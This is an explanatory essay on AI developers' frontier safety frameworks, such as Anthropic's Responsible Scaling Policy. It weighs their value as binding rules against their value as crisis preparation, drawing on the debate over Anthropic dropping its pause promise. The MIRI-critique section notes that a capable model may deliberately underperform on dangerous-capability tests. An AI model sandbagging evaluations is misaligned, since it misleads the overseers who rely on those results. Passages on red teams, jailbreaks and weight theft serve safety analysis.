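# What AI companies' safety frameworks achieve as preparation for crises

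## What is a frontier safety framework, and what would it mean to value it as preparation?

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI uses the name Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the risks they cover are rare but very harmful events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

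A frontier safety framework can be read as a set of rules or as preparation. As a set of rules, it matters because it forbids or requires actions, above all a pause in development or release, when the company would rather carry on. As preparation, it matters because writing and following it builds skills, tools and procedures that the company will need when something goes wrong. The same text can support both readings, but keeping every promise in it does not guarantee that a company will handle its first real emergency well, and a company that breaks one might still handle a crisis well because of the work that went into the framework.

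### What the documents contain

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks it could find in December 2025. The risk areas they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each area, a company typically sets a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which it will strengthen its safeguards. It typically also describes the evaluations (tests) that show how close a model is to that threshold.

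There are two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. The rest of a typical framework covers who decides, who checks, and how the company will revise it. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the harm scenarios from which the company derives its thresholds.

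| Element | Frameworks containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Procedure for updates | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Effort to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

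A third of the frameworks therefore have no condition for halting development, the provision that matters most if a framework is read as a set of rules. METR's list also doesn't include rehearsing a response or what the company does after an incident, which would matter most if a framework is read as preparation.

A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two thresholds that apply in sequence in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The first concerns raw ability; Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology. Once a model passes it, the company adds safeguards and then tests whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. If the risk is still too high, the release has to wait.

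### One commitment, from test to action

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, follows one such promise in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment.

The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice well enough that the novice has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or similar weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a chance above 10 percent might count as substantial. The "then" is that the company may release the model only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice,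 and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

The most direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can approximate it by having people attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, testers usually asked the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. Answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through making a weapon, so a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. One that does badly is probably far from the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance.

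Suppose the model does well on the tests. A sensible commitment includes a buffer, so it takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before there is proof. Engineers train the model to refuse the dangerous requests and set up other AI systems to watch for them. Then a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to extract the advice anyway. If the red team fails and the weights are secure enough, the release goes ahead. If the red team succeeds, the release waits, and work on more capable models probably has to pause too.

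Anthropic reached this point in May 2025, when it switched on its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, reports in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Although the primer calls the capability a "tripwire", Anthropic had to make a judgement call without knowing whether the model had crossed it.

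### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea publicly in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. It asked developers to cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling up would be unsafe, the protections they relied on, the evaluations that would give early warning, the response if a model passed the limits, and accountability for all of it. The response was to include readiness to pause. METR had already been consulting with several parties, and Anthropic's first policy had taken effect on 19 September, according to its version history. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

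Governments then began to expect many companies to do what three were already doing. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define the thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies also promise, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

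Four more companies signed later. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to an update of the International AI Safety Report summarised in MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). METR also counted twelve that December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had issued other kinds of documents.

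The frameworks change often. Anthropic's framework went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a ninth. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because a California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

### What would count as success

A framework read as a rule succeeds if the company stops when its own threshold requires it to. Much of the public praise in Seoul reflected this view. In the UK government's press release for the event, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks, and METR's founder Beth Barnes spoke of "red lines".

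The documents look weak when judged as rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against risk-management criteria, and the best earned about a third of the marks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the newer versions fuller but still with "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority. Unclear decision authority would also be a defect in a framework valued as preparation, because a company that has not settled who can order a shutdown will lose time in an emergency. But these assessments cover what companies wrote down, so a low mark doesn't establish how well a company would perform.

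As preparation, a framework succeeds if the company detects a crisis, decides what to do and acts faster and better than it would have without the framework. This is harder to check, because no one can observe what the same company would have done without it. Suppose a company adopts a framework, hires a monitoring team to comply with it, and a year later the team catches a serious attempt at misuse. The framework deserves credit only if the company would not have hired the team anyway and the team's preparation improved the outcome. The first condition concerns whether frameworks make companies readier and the second whether readiness helps in a real crisis, and either can hold without the other.

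The early documents do contain arguments for preparation. METR wrote in 2023 that adopting a policy makes a developer work out which dangerous capabilities its current protections could not handle and which improvements are most urgent. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that a company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years can work backwards and staff its teams in time. Karnofsky later called this a forcing function, a target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

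Most of this, however, concerns having safeguards ready before a dangerous capability arrives, which is narrower than being ready for a crisis. METR did use the word "practice", but it meant practice for future regulation. The Carnegie primer states that if-then commitments are designed mainly for risks where prevention, as opposed to response, is feasible and important. Valuing frameworks as crisis preparation therefore means counting on a benefit that their designers mostly did not aim for. That benefit may still be real, because a team that has spent a year watching for misuse has presumably learned things that would help it in an emergency.

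### Plans, planning and rehearsal

The idea that planning can be worth more than the plan is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from Dwight Eisenhower, who as US president told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library confirms the quotation and the occasion. Eisenhower said he had heard the line long ago in the Army. According to research by the website Quote Investigator, reposted in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), he had used a similar line in a 1950 letter and credited it to an unnamed soldier.

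Eisenhower led up to the remark with a story about maps, which Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) transcribes. Before the United States entered the First World War, officers at the Army's staff college at Leavenworth worked through their problems on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to study French ground and brought in maps of places where the American army "just might fight a battle", such as Gettysburg and the area around Leavenworth. About two years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower went on to say that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. He said the first thing to do is throw the plans out of the window and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot start to work, "intelligently at least".

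That last clause sums up the preparation reading, but it is an old soldier's testimony, and no comparison supports it. The story also does not fit the moral perfectly. Officers who had trained on the discarded French maps would have known the ground, so the content of the old exercises might have been useful in this case.

Emergency planners distinguish between a plan, planning and readiness. A plan is the document. Planning is the work of producing and revising it, which includes finding out who has access to what and who disagrees with whom. Readiness is the ability to detect a crisis, decide and act in time. An organisation can have a long plan and very little readiness. Planners use exercises to build readiness and to measure it.

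Exercises differ in how much of the real response people carry out. Suppose a stranger has found a way past the safeguards on a model that can give weapons advice. In a tabletop exercise, the heads of security, engineering and communications, along with whoever has the power to take the model offline, talk through what they would do as a facilitator feeds them news. This can show that two people each believe the decision is theirs, but not whether the off switch works. A drill can test the switch because people perform a single task for real, with an on-call engineer cutting off access while someone times it. An operational exercise combines the tasks. Staff have to spot a planted attack, pass the warning up, get a decision, block the attack and inform outsiders, using the actual equipment for some or all of it.

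The Frontier Model Forum lists tabletop exercises among the methods developers use to work out how a risk might unfold, and so where to set thresholds. This is a different purpose from rehearsing the company's own response.

An after-action review is a structured discussion, held after an exercise or a real event, of what was meant to happen, what did happen and why. In the imagined case, reviewers might find from the log that the monitoring system flagged the attack within minutes, but that nobody read the warning for three hours because the person on the contact list had changed jobs. The remedy would be to correct the list, name a deputy and run the drill again.

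## Why do some people value the frameworks as preparation more than as rules?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first frameworks and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, has made the fullest case for valuing them as preparation. He published it on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause. He was defending his own work and his employer's decision, and he is married to Anthropic's president. But he describes in unusual detail how a framework operates inside a company, and he concedes much to his critics.

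### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky says that in 2023 he wanted the frameworks to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to get them to try out practices that governments could later require of everyone, and to increase agreement about which AI abilities are dangerous and what would reduce the danger. A long voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but his goals didn't depend on it.

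On this view, the frameworks' benefits don't depend on unbreakable promises. If several companies already filter requests about biological weapons, a legislature can require filters more easily, because the companies have shown that filters are affordable. It makes little difference whether those companies were free to stop filtering.

Karnofsky argues that the risk of embarrassment can make a company work urgently on safeguards even without a binding promise. If a company announces that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without certain safeguards, and then builds the model without them, it has publicly failed by its own standard. The announcement also creates pressure inside the company. Protecting a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into ignoring its restrictions, takes work from teams with different managers and priorities. Some engineers have to make the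 safety filters cheaper to run, while other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block. Once everyone knows that the leadership has publicly backed the goal, a manager who wants to delay the work has to explain why, and colleagues can raise the matter with more senior managers.

Karnofsky admits this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training models. He thinks better-chosen goals can make up for that, and says he runs a faster five kilometres when chasing a personal record than when chasing the world record. He also says frameworks rely on companies having some people who take them seriously. This is a major limitation, because outsiders most want frameworks to work at the companies that worry least about catastrophe.

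Karnofsky's case against rigid promises starts from how little anyone knows about future AI. A promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing in a situation it foresaw correctly, but can make it harder to do the right thing if the company foresaw the situation wrongly. Staff may then end up satisfying the letter of a requirement they think is pointless. Anthropic's earlier policy called for much stronger safeguards at higher capability levels, and people generally took these to include protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leadership thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equivalent.

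Karnofsky argues that this began to distort risk assessment. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have had to stop or slow down while its competitors carried on. The people assessing the model knew this, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think their judgements were unreasonable, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

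The mechanism is plausible, and it would matter in a crisis, because a company reluctant to recognise danger will react late. But dropping the promise removes only part of the pressure, because a company that calls its own model dangerous may still lose customers and attract regulators.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's "grey zone" is the period in which a company can no longer make a strong case that its model's risk is low, but can't show convincingly that it is high either. Anthropic was in this position when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic explained that its models had passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available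 by the time they finish.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evidence is compatible with anything from a one in 10,000 to a one in 20 chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Whether a rule stops the model then depends on who has the burden of proof, because a rule that requires proof of safety would stop it and one that requires proof of danger would not.

The early proposals underestimated this problem. In 2023, METR suggested that a policy could let a company continue past its limits if other developers' progress was creating unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough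 to persuade governments to act. A company that paused alone in the grey zone would have little evidence to show. He expects it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them well in advance.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade the rest of the world. It is a weaker argument against pausing, since anyone who finds a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe unacceptable will want to stop until somebody can rule it out. It also gives a company a reason to prepare, because having safeguards ready early is useful whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

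### What Anthropic changed, and why

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, compare the old and new policies in detail. The main differences are these:

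| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it lacks the required safeguards | No such promise |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In place | Still in place, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state-level thieves | A company commitment at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model that squeezes two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
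| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, largely undefined | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Risk reporting | System cards describing models and their test results | Also Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

The old promise always had an exception, and Anthropic later widened it. As Williams and Freund note in a footnote, the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version allowed them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation. In both versions, the company started with strong safeguards that it might relax. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker ones and adds more if other companies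 do so or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous evidence had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at higher levels would be hard for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

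Competition also played a large part. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In June 2026 it still warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), but it wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. Anthropic has also made smaller changes. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has the same main parts as version 3.0.

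### Planning for warning signs

People can value preparation without sharing Karnofsky's doubts about binding promises. A simpler form of the view is that companies should decide how to respond to warning signs before they appear. People who expect dangerous AI next year and people who don't expect it for decades can agree on what a company should do if a test shows that a model can help build a weapon. METR made this point in 2023 and added that a policy needs clear procedures so that companies test reliably and respond in time.

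The main reason to plan early is timing. Karnofsky wrote in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer that dangerous abilities might emerge quickly, while the safeguards against them take a long time to build. He conceded that the risks people plan for may turn out to be the wrong ones. But many threats require the same safeguards, so strong security for model weights might help against a danger nobody has thought of. Valuing the frameworks for this reason is also compatible with strict rules, since a company can plan in advance to pause.

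A more ambitious proposal would make frameworks part of a national emergency system. In February 2025, China included AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They match a framework's thresholds and planned safeguards to prevention, and its regular tests for dangerous abilities to monitoring.

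That leaves out what happens once an emergency has begun. For the response phase, the paper suggests that companies restrict access to the dangerous model and report to the authorities. For recovery, it suggests investigations that don't assign blame and regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. By its own account, the paper is more concerned with fire-resistant building codes than with fire escapes, and much of what it calls emergency preparedness is prevention that a company could carry out without ever rehearsing a shutdown.

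They also want the Chinese government to make frameworks compulsory, citing Anthropic's abandoned promise as evidence that voluntary ones may not last. They value frameworks as preparation, but unlike Karnofsky, they see the events of February 2026 as a reason for firmer rules.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many people had taken Anthropic's old policy as a promise, some because Anthropic employees had told them it was one. The blogger Mowshowitz collects much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him that the policy bound them as Odysseus was bound to the mast, so that they could not give in to temptation later. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their systems from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained publicly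 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic would not move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that the exchange is a poor example, but says the company and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression, but argues in its defence that it always kept the right to revise the policy, and that this revision took about a year of effort.

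Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. His complaint is compatible with valuing the frameworks as preparation. It does raise doubts about the theory that companies act to avoid embarrassment, since Anthropic abandoned the policy despite headlines about a broken safety pledge. Karnofsky's year of effort suggests that a public promise creates real resistance to change inside a company, though in this case not enough to prevent it.

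Mowshowitz says people decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly based on its promises, and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other later. He approves of Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before it had to act on it, but doesn't think this makes up for the broken promises. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, but Mowshowitz notes that their anger was what enforced the policy. He expects Anthropic to invest less in precautions without the threat of having to stop, and he wants its staff to say "intending" where they now say "committed".

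The reply from Anthropic's side is that detailed goals and Risk Reports give outsiders something more useful to criticise than the wording of a promise. Thomas argues that the early policies led people to ask whether the company was keeping its commitments, when they should also have asked whether those commitments were good for safety. There is also a little evidence that non-binding goals can get work done. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met a goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

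Mowshowitz accepts much of the case for valuing the frameworks as preparation. "Even when plans are worthless, planning is essential," he writes, echoing Eisenhower. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost.

Anthropic has since held back a model without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. The pause applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and the company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits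 pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back once the promise was gone. But six weeks is short, and because investors welcomed the delay, it doesn't show what the company would do if stopping were expensive.

### What the change gained and lost

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, invoke its exception and argue that its own models added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. They also see gains in the Risk Reports, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside can use it, and no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

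Williams and Freund think the main loss is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable signal of danger because it required a sacrifice. A Risk Report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high but defends the release won't have the same effect. The loss of the promise to pause troubles them less than it does some critics, because the promise always had an exception and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reporting.

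Chris Painter, METR's policy director, welcomed the transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. His worry applies to preparation as well as to rules, because even a well-rehearsed team needs a signal that an emergency has started. A threshold provides one by marking the point at which people should stop treating a situation as normal.

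Williams and Freund suggest some promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. A staffing promise would require a company to prepare, but not to pause. It would also avoid much of the problem Karnofsky describes, because it would apply whether or not anyone had found a model to be dangerous.

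### Could preparation create false confidence?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, object to the frameworks on different grounds. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five of them in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting others, and allow for those it can't yet detect. They found that the frameworks largely ignored the need to allow for undetected dangers.

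Collman and colleagues also criticise the tests on more technical grounds. A test shows only the minimum a model can do. A user may later get more out of the model with better prompts or further training, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. Companies that treat a low score as proof of limited ability are therefore mistaking a lower bound for an upper bound. Collman and colleagues also complain that none of the frameworks includes a process for estimating the total probability of catastrophe or states how much risk would be acceptable. Engineers at organisations such as NASA often publish such figures.

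A company that uses its framework as preparation can train hard for the dangers on its list and then believe it is ready for dangers in general. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough, yet it also promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out was substantial.

Karnofsky had already conceded part of this in the Carnegie primer, writing that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the approach cautious enough. Version 3.0 also partly answers one complaint, since Risk Reports include an assessment of overall risk. But Karnofsky wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of commercial harm, while Collman and colleagues think companies should stop whenever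 the estimated risk exceeds the benefits. They expect an honest estimate to show that it does, so better preparation won't satisfy them.

Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to plan for a pause and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. One review found this step in none of the other frameworks it covered, and Anthropic had removed it by the time of the review. The removal should trouble people who value the frameworks as preparation, whatever they think of promising to pause, because a company that has worked out how to survive a pause is readier for an emergency that forces one.

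### Is preparation an excuse found afterwards?

A sceptic might suspect that people began to praise the frameworks as preparation only after the rules had failed. This can be partly checked against what the frameworks' designers wrote in 2023 and 2024.

People were making the case for the frameworks as preparation well before Anthropic dropped its promise. METR argued in September 2023 that a policy shows a developer which protections are most urgent, though it already expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month later Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind such policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around key protective measures. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer advised planning safeguards in advance, but it also warned readers not to expect voluntary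 commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

Christiano, METR and Karnofsky also treated pausing as important. Christiano adds in the same sentence that such policies raise the probability of a pause if the protective measures aren't ready. METR wanted companies to be prepared to stop, indefinitely in extreme cases. Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment includes the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". Anthropic went further in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government. It called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

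Habryka, who is not inclined to defend Karnofsky, says that Karnofsky always described the commitments to him as weaker than other employees did. So Karnofsky did not invent the goals of preparation afterwards. That charge is fairer against Anthropic, which had put the pause first when it presented its policy to a government.

The expected motive for preparing also changed. METR wrote in 2023 that a policy commits a developer to succeed at protective measures "if it wants to keep scaling" past a dangerous point. The threat of having to stop was meant to drive the work. Karnofsky now relies mainly on public goals and developers' wish to avoid embarrassment, and he calls it very much an open question whether these will be as powerful. Evidence that the old policies produced good safeguards doesn't show whether the new ones will, because developers did some of that work while a pause was still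 officially possible.

### Two claims to test

The preparation reading combines two claims about cause and effect: that frameworks produce readiness, and that readiness improves the response when a crisis comes.

The benefit of frameworks as preparation depends on how many more companies prepare because of them and how much preparation reduces harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of AI companies would have a rehearsed response to a stolen model without frameworks, and 60 percent would have one with them. Suppose also that a theft leads to serious harm 30 percent of the time at unprepared companies and 20 percent of the time at prepared ones. Frameworks would then lower the overall chance of serious harm after a theft from 26 percent to 24 percent. Both effects are fairly large, but together they reduce the risk by only two percentage points, and if either were zero, frameworks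 would not reduce it.

Evidence for the claim that frameworks prepare companies for crises has to come from the companies. It would include teams, tools and exercises that a company would have postponed or never started without its framework. The claim would be doubtful if companies without frameworks had done the same work, or if complying with a framework had drawn staff away from something more useful. Karnofsky's testimony supports the claim for some safeguards at one company, but he has said much less about rehearsing a response to a crisis.

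There have been few AI crises to show whether preparation helps. Governments, hospitals, armies and hazardous industries have faced many more, and some had prepared much better than others. If the well-prepared ones did no better in a crisis, an AI company could follow its framework perfectly and still be no safer in an emergency.

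## How could writing a plan improve the response to a crisis?

Writing a plan helps in a crisis only if it changes something before the crisis starts. For example, writing the plan may lead a company to start building a safeguard it would otherwise have put off, or to find a flaw in its procedures while there is still time to fix it. These benefits depend on different conditions, and a company can easily get one without the others.

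### Starting slow work early

Some safeguards take longer to build than a crisis allows. Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build, and the company gets W months of warning before it needs it. If earlier preparation amounts to a head start of H months, the number of months the company has to do without the safeguard is

gap = max(0, L − W − H).

The gap is zero if the company finishes in time.

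Suppose a filter that blocks a new kind of dangerous request takes nine months to build, and the warning comes two months before the crisis. An unprepared company would face the crisis without the filter for seven months. A five-month head start would cut that gap to two months, but the company would have to guess in advance which filter it would need. If there is a 40 percent chance that the prepared filter fits the crisis that comes, the expected reduction in the gap is 40 percent of five months, or two months.

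A plan can give a company a head start on building a safeguard, such as a filter, but this helps only if the warning before the crisis is shorter than the time needed to build it. A company with nine months' notice could start from nothing and still finish. The early work also has to stay usable, and a filter tuned to last year's model may not. Above all, someone has to have done the work, because a plan that only promises to build the filter saves no time.

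The formula probably overstates the benefit, because people work faster in an emergency. A job that normally takes nine months might take five once it is the chief executive's main concern. The unprepared company's gap would then be three months, which is the most a head start could save. But some work, such as vetting staff or replacing hardware, is hard to speed up, and an early start helps most with that work.

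During the remaining two months, the company may run the model unprotected and expose the public to the danger, unless a rule requires it to wait. Preparation shortens this gap and may also make such a rule easier to keep, since a company is more likely to accept two months of delay than seven. Neither preparation nor a rule helps much if thieves already have a copy of the model.

### Settling who decides and whom to call

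Crises bring together people who have never worked with each other. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994), which draws on about four decades of research, cites a Canadian team that counted 346 organisations at the scene of a large fire near Nanticoke in 1990. Quarantelli's own Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware counted 68 fire departments at another disaster. Organisations in a disaster also lose some control over their own affairs, because the police may close off their premises or a government agency may take over decisions that local managers normally make.

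An AI company that discovered that a model had been stolen might have to deal with the police, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and rival developers within hours. Agreements made beforehand would save time if the people who made them were still in their jobs and both sides understood them the same way. The person named to make decisions would also need real power to make them. An engineer with written permission to take a model offline may still hesitate if doing so would cost millions and nobody has ever done it.

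Quarantelli thinks planners worry too much about who is in charge. In a disaster that hits a whole community, the police, hospitals and utilities each have their own authority and have to act at the same time, so he recommends coordinating them and thinks central command is unworkable. This advice suits a company's dealings with outsiders, but is less useful for its internal decisions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down, an option with no equivalent in a city-wide disaster, and somebody must have the authority to do so.

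He also warns against expecting old rivalries to disappear in a disaster. A police force and a fire department that distrust each other in ordinary times will probably still distrust each other then. If a company's sales and security teams have spent a year arguing about how many customers a filter may inconvenience, they are unlikely to agree during an attack unless someone has settled the argument beforehand.

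### Linking a cue to an action

People often fail to do things they sincerely intend to do. Psychologists distinguish a goal intention, such as "I want to eat more fruit", from an implementation intention, which ties an action to a situation, such as "If I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of whether adding an implementation intention helps people reach their goals. On average, people who made these if-then plans did better by 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan did better than about 74 percent of those without one. The tests involved more than 8,000 people, according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, who note that the plans add to the benefit of having the goal.

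*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a much larger analysis covering 642 tests, found a wider range of effects, from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. At the bottom of that range, the average person with a plan did better than only about 61 percent of those without one. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and badly wanted to reach the goal. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), a review of 42 studies, found an effect of 0.31, also near the lower end of that range.

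Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, describe two processes that seem to produce the effect. Making the plan keeps the situation easy to call to mind, so people notice it sooner when it arises. It also links the situation to the action strongly enough that they can start without deliberating. Both would help someone woken by an alarm at night.

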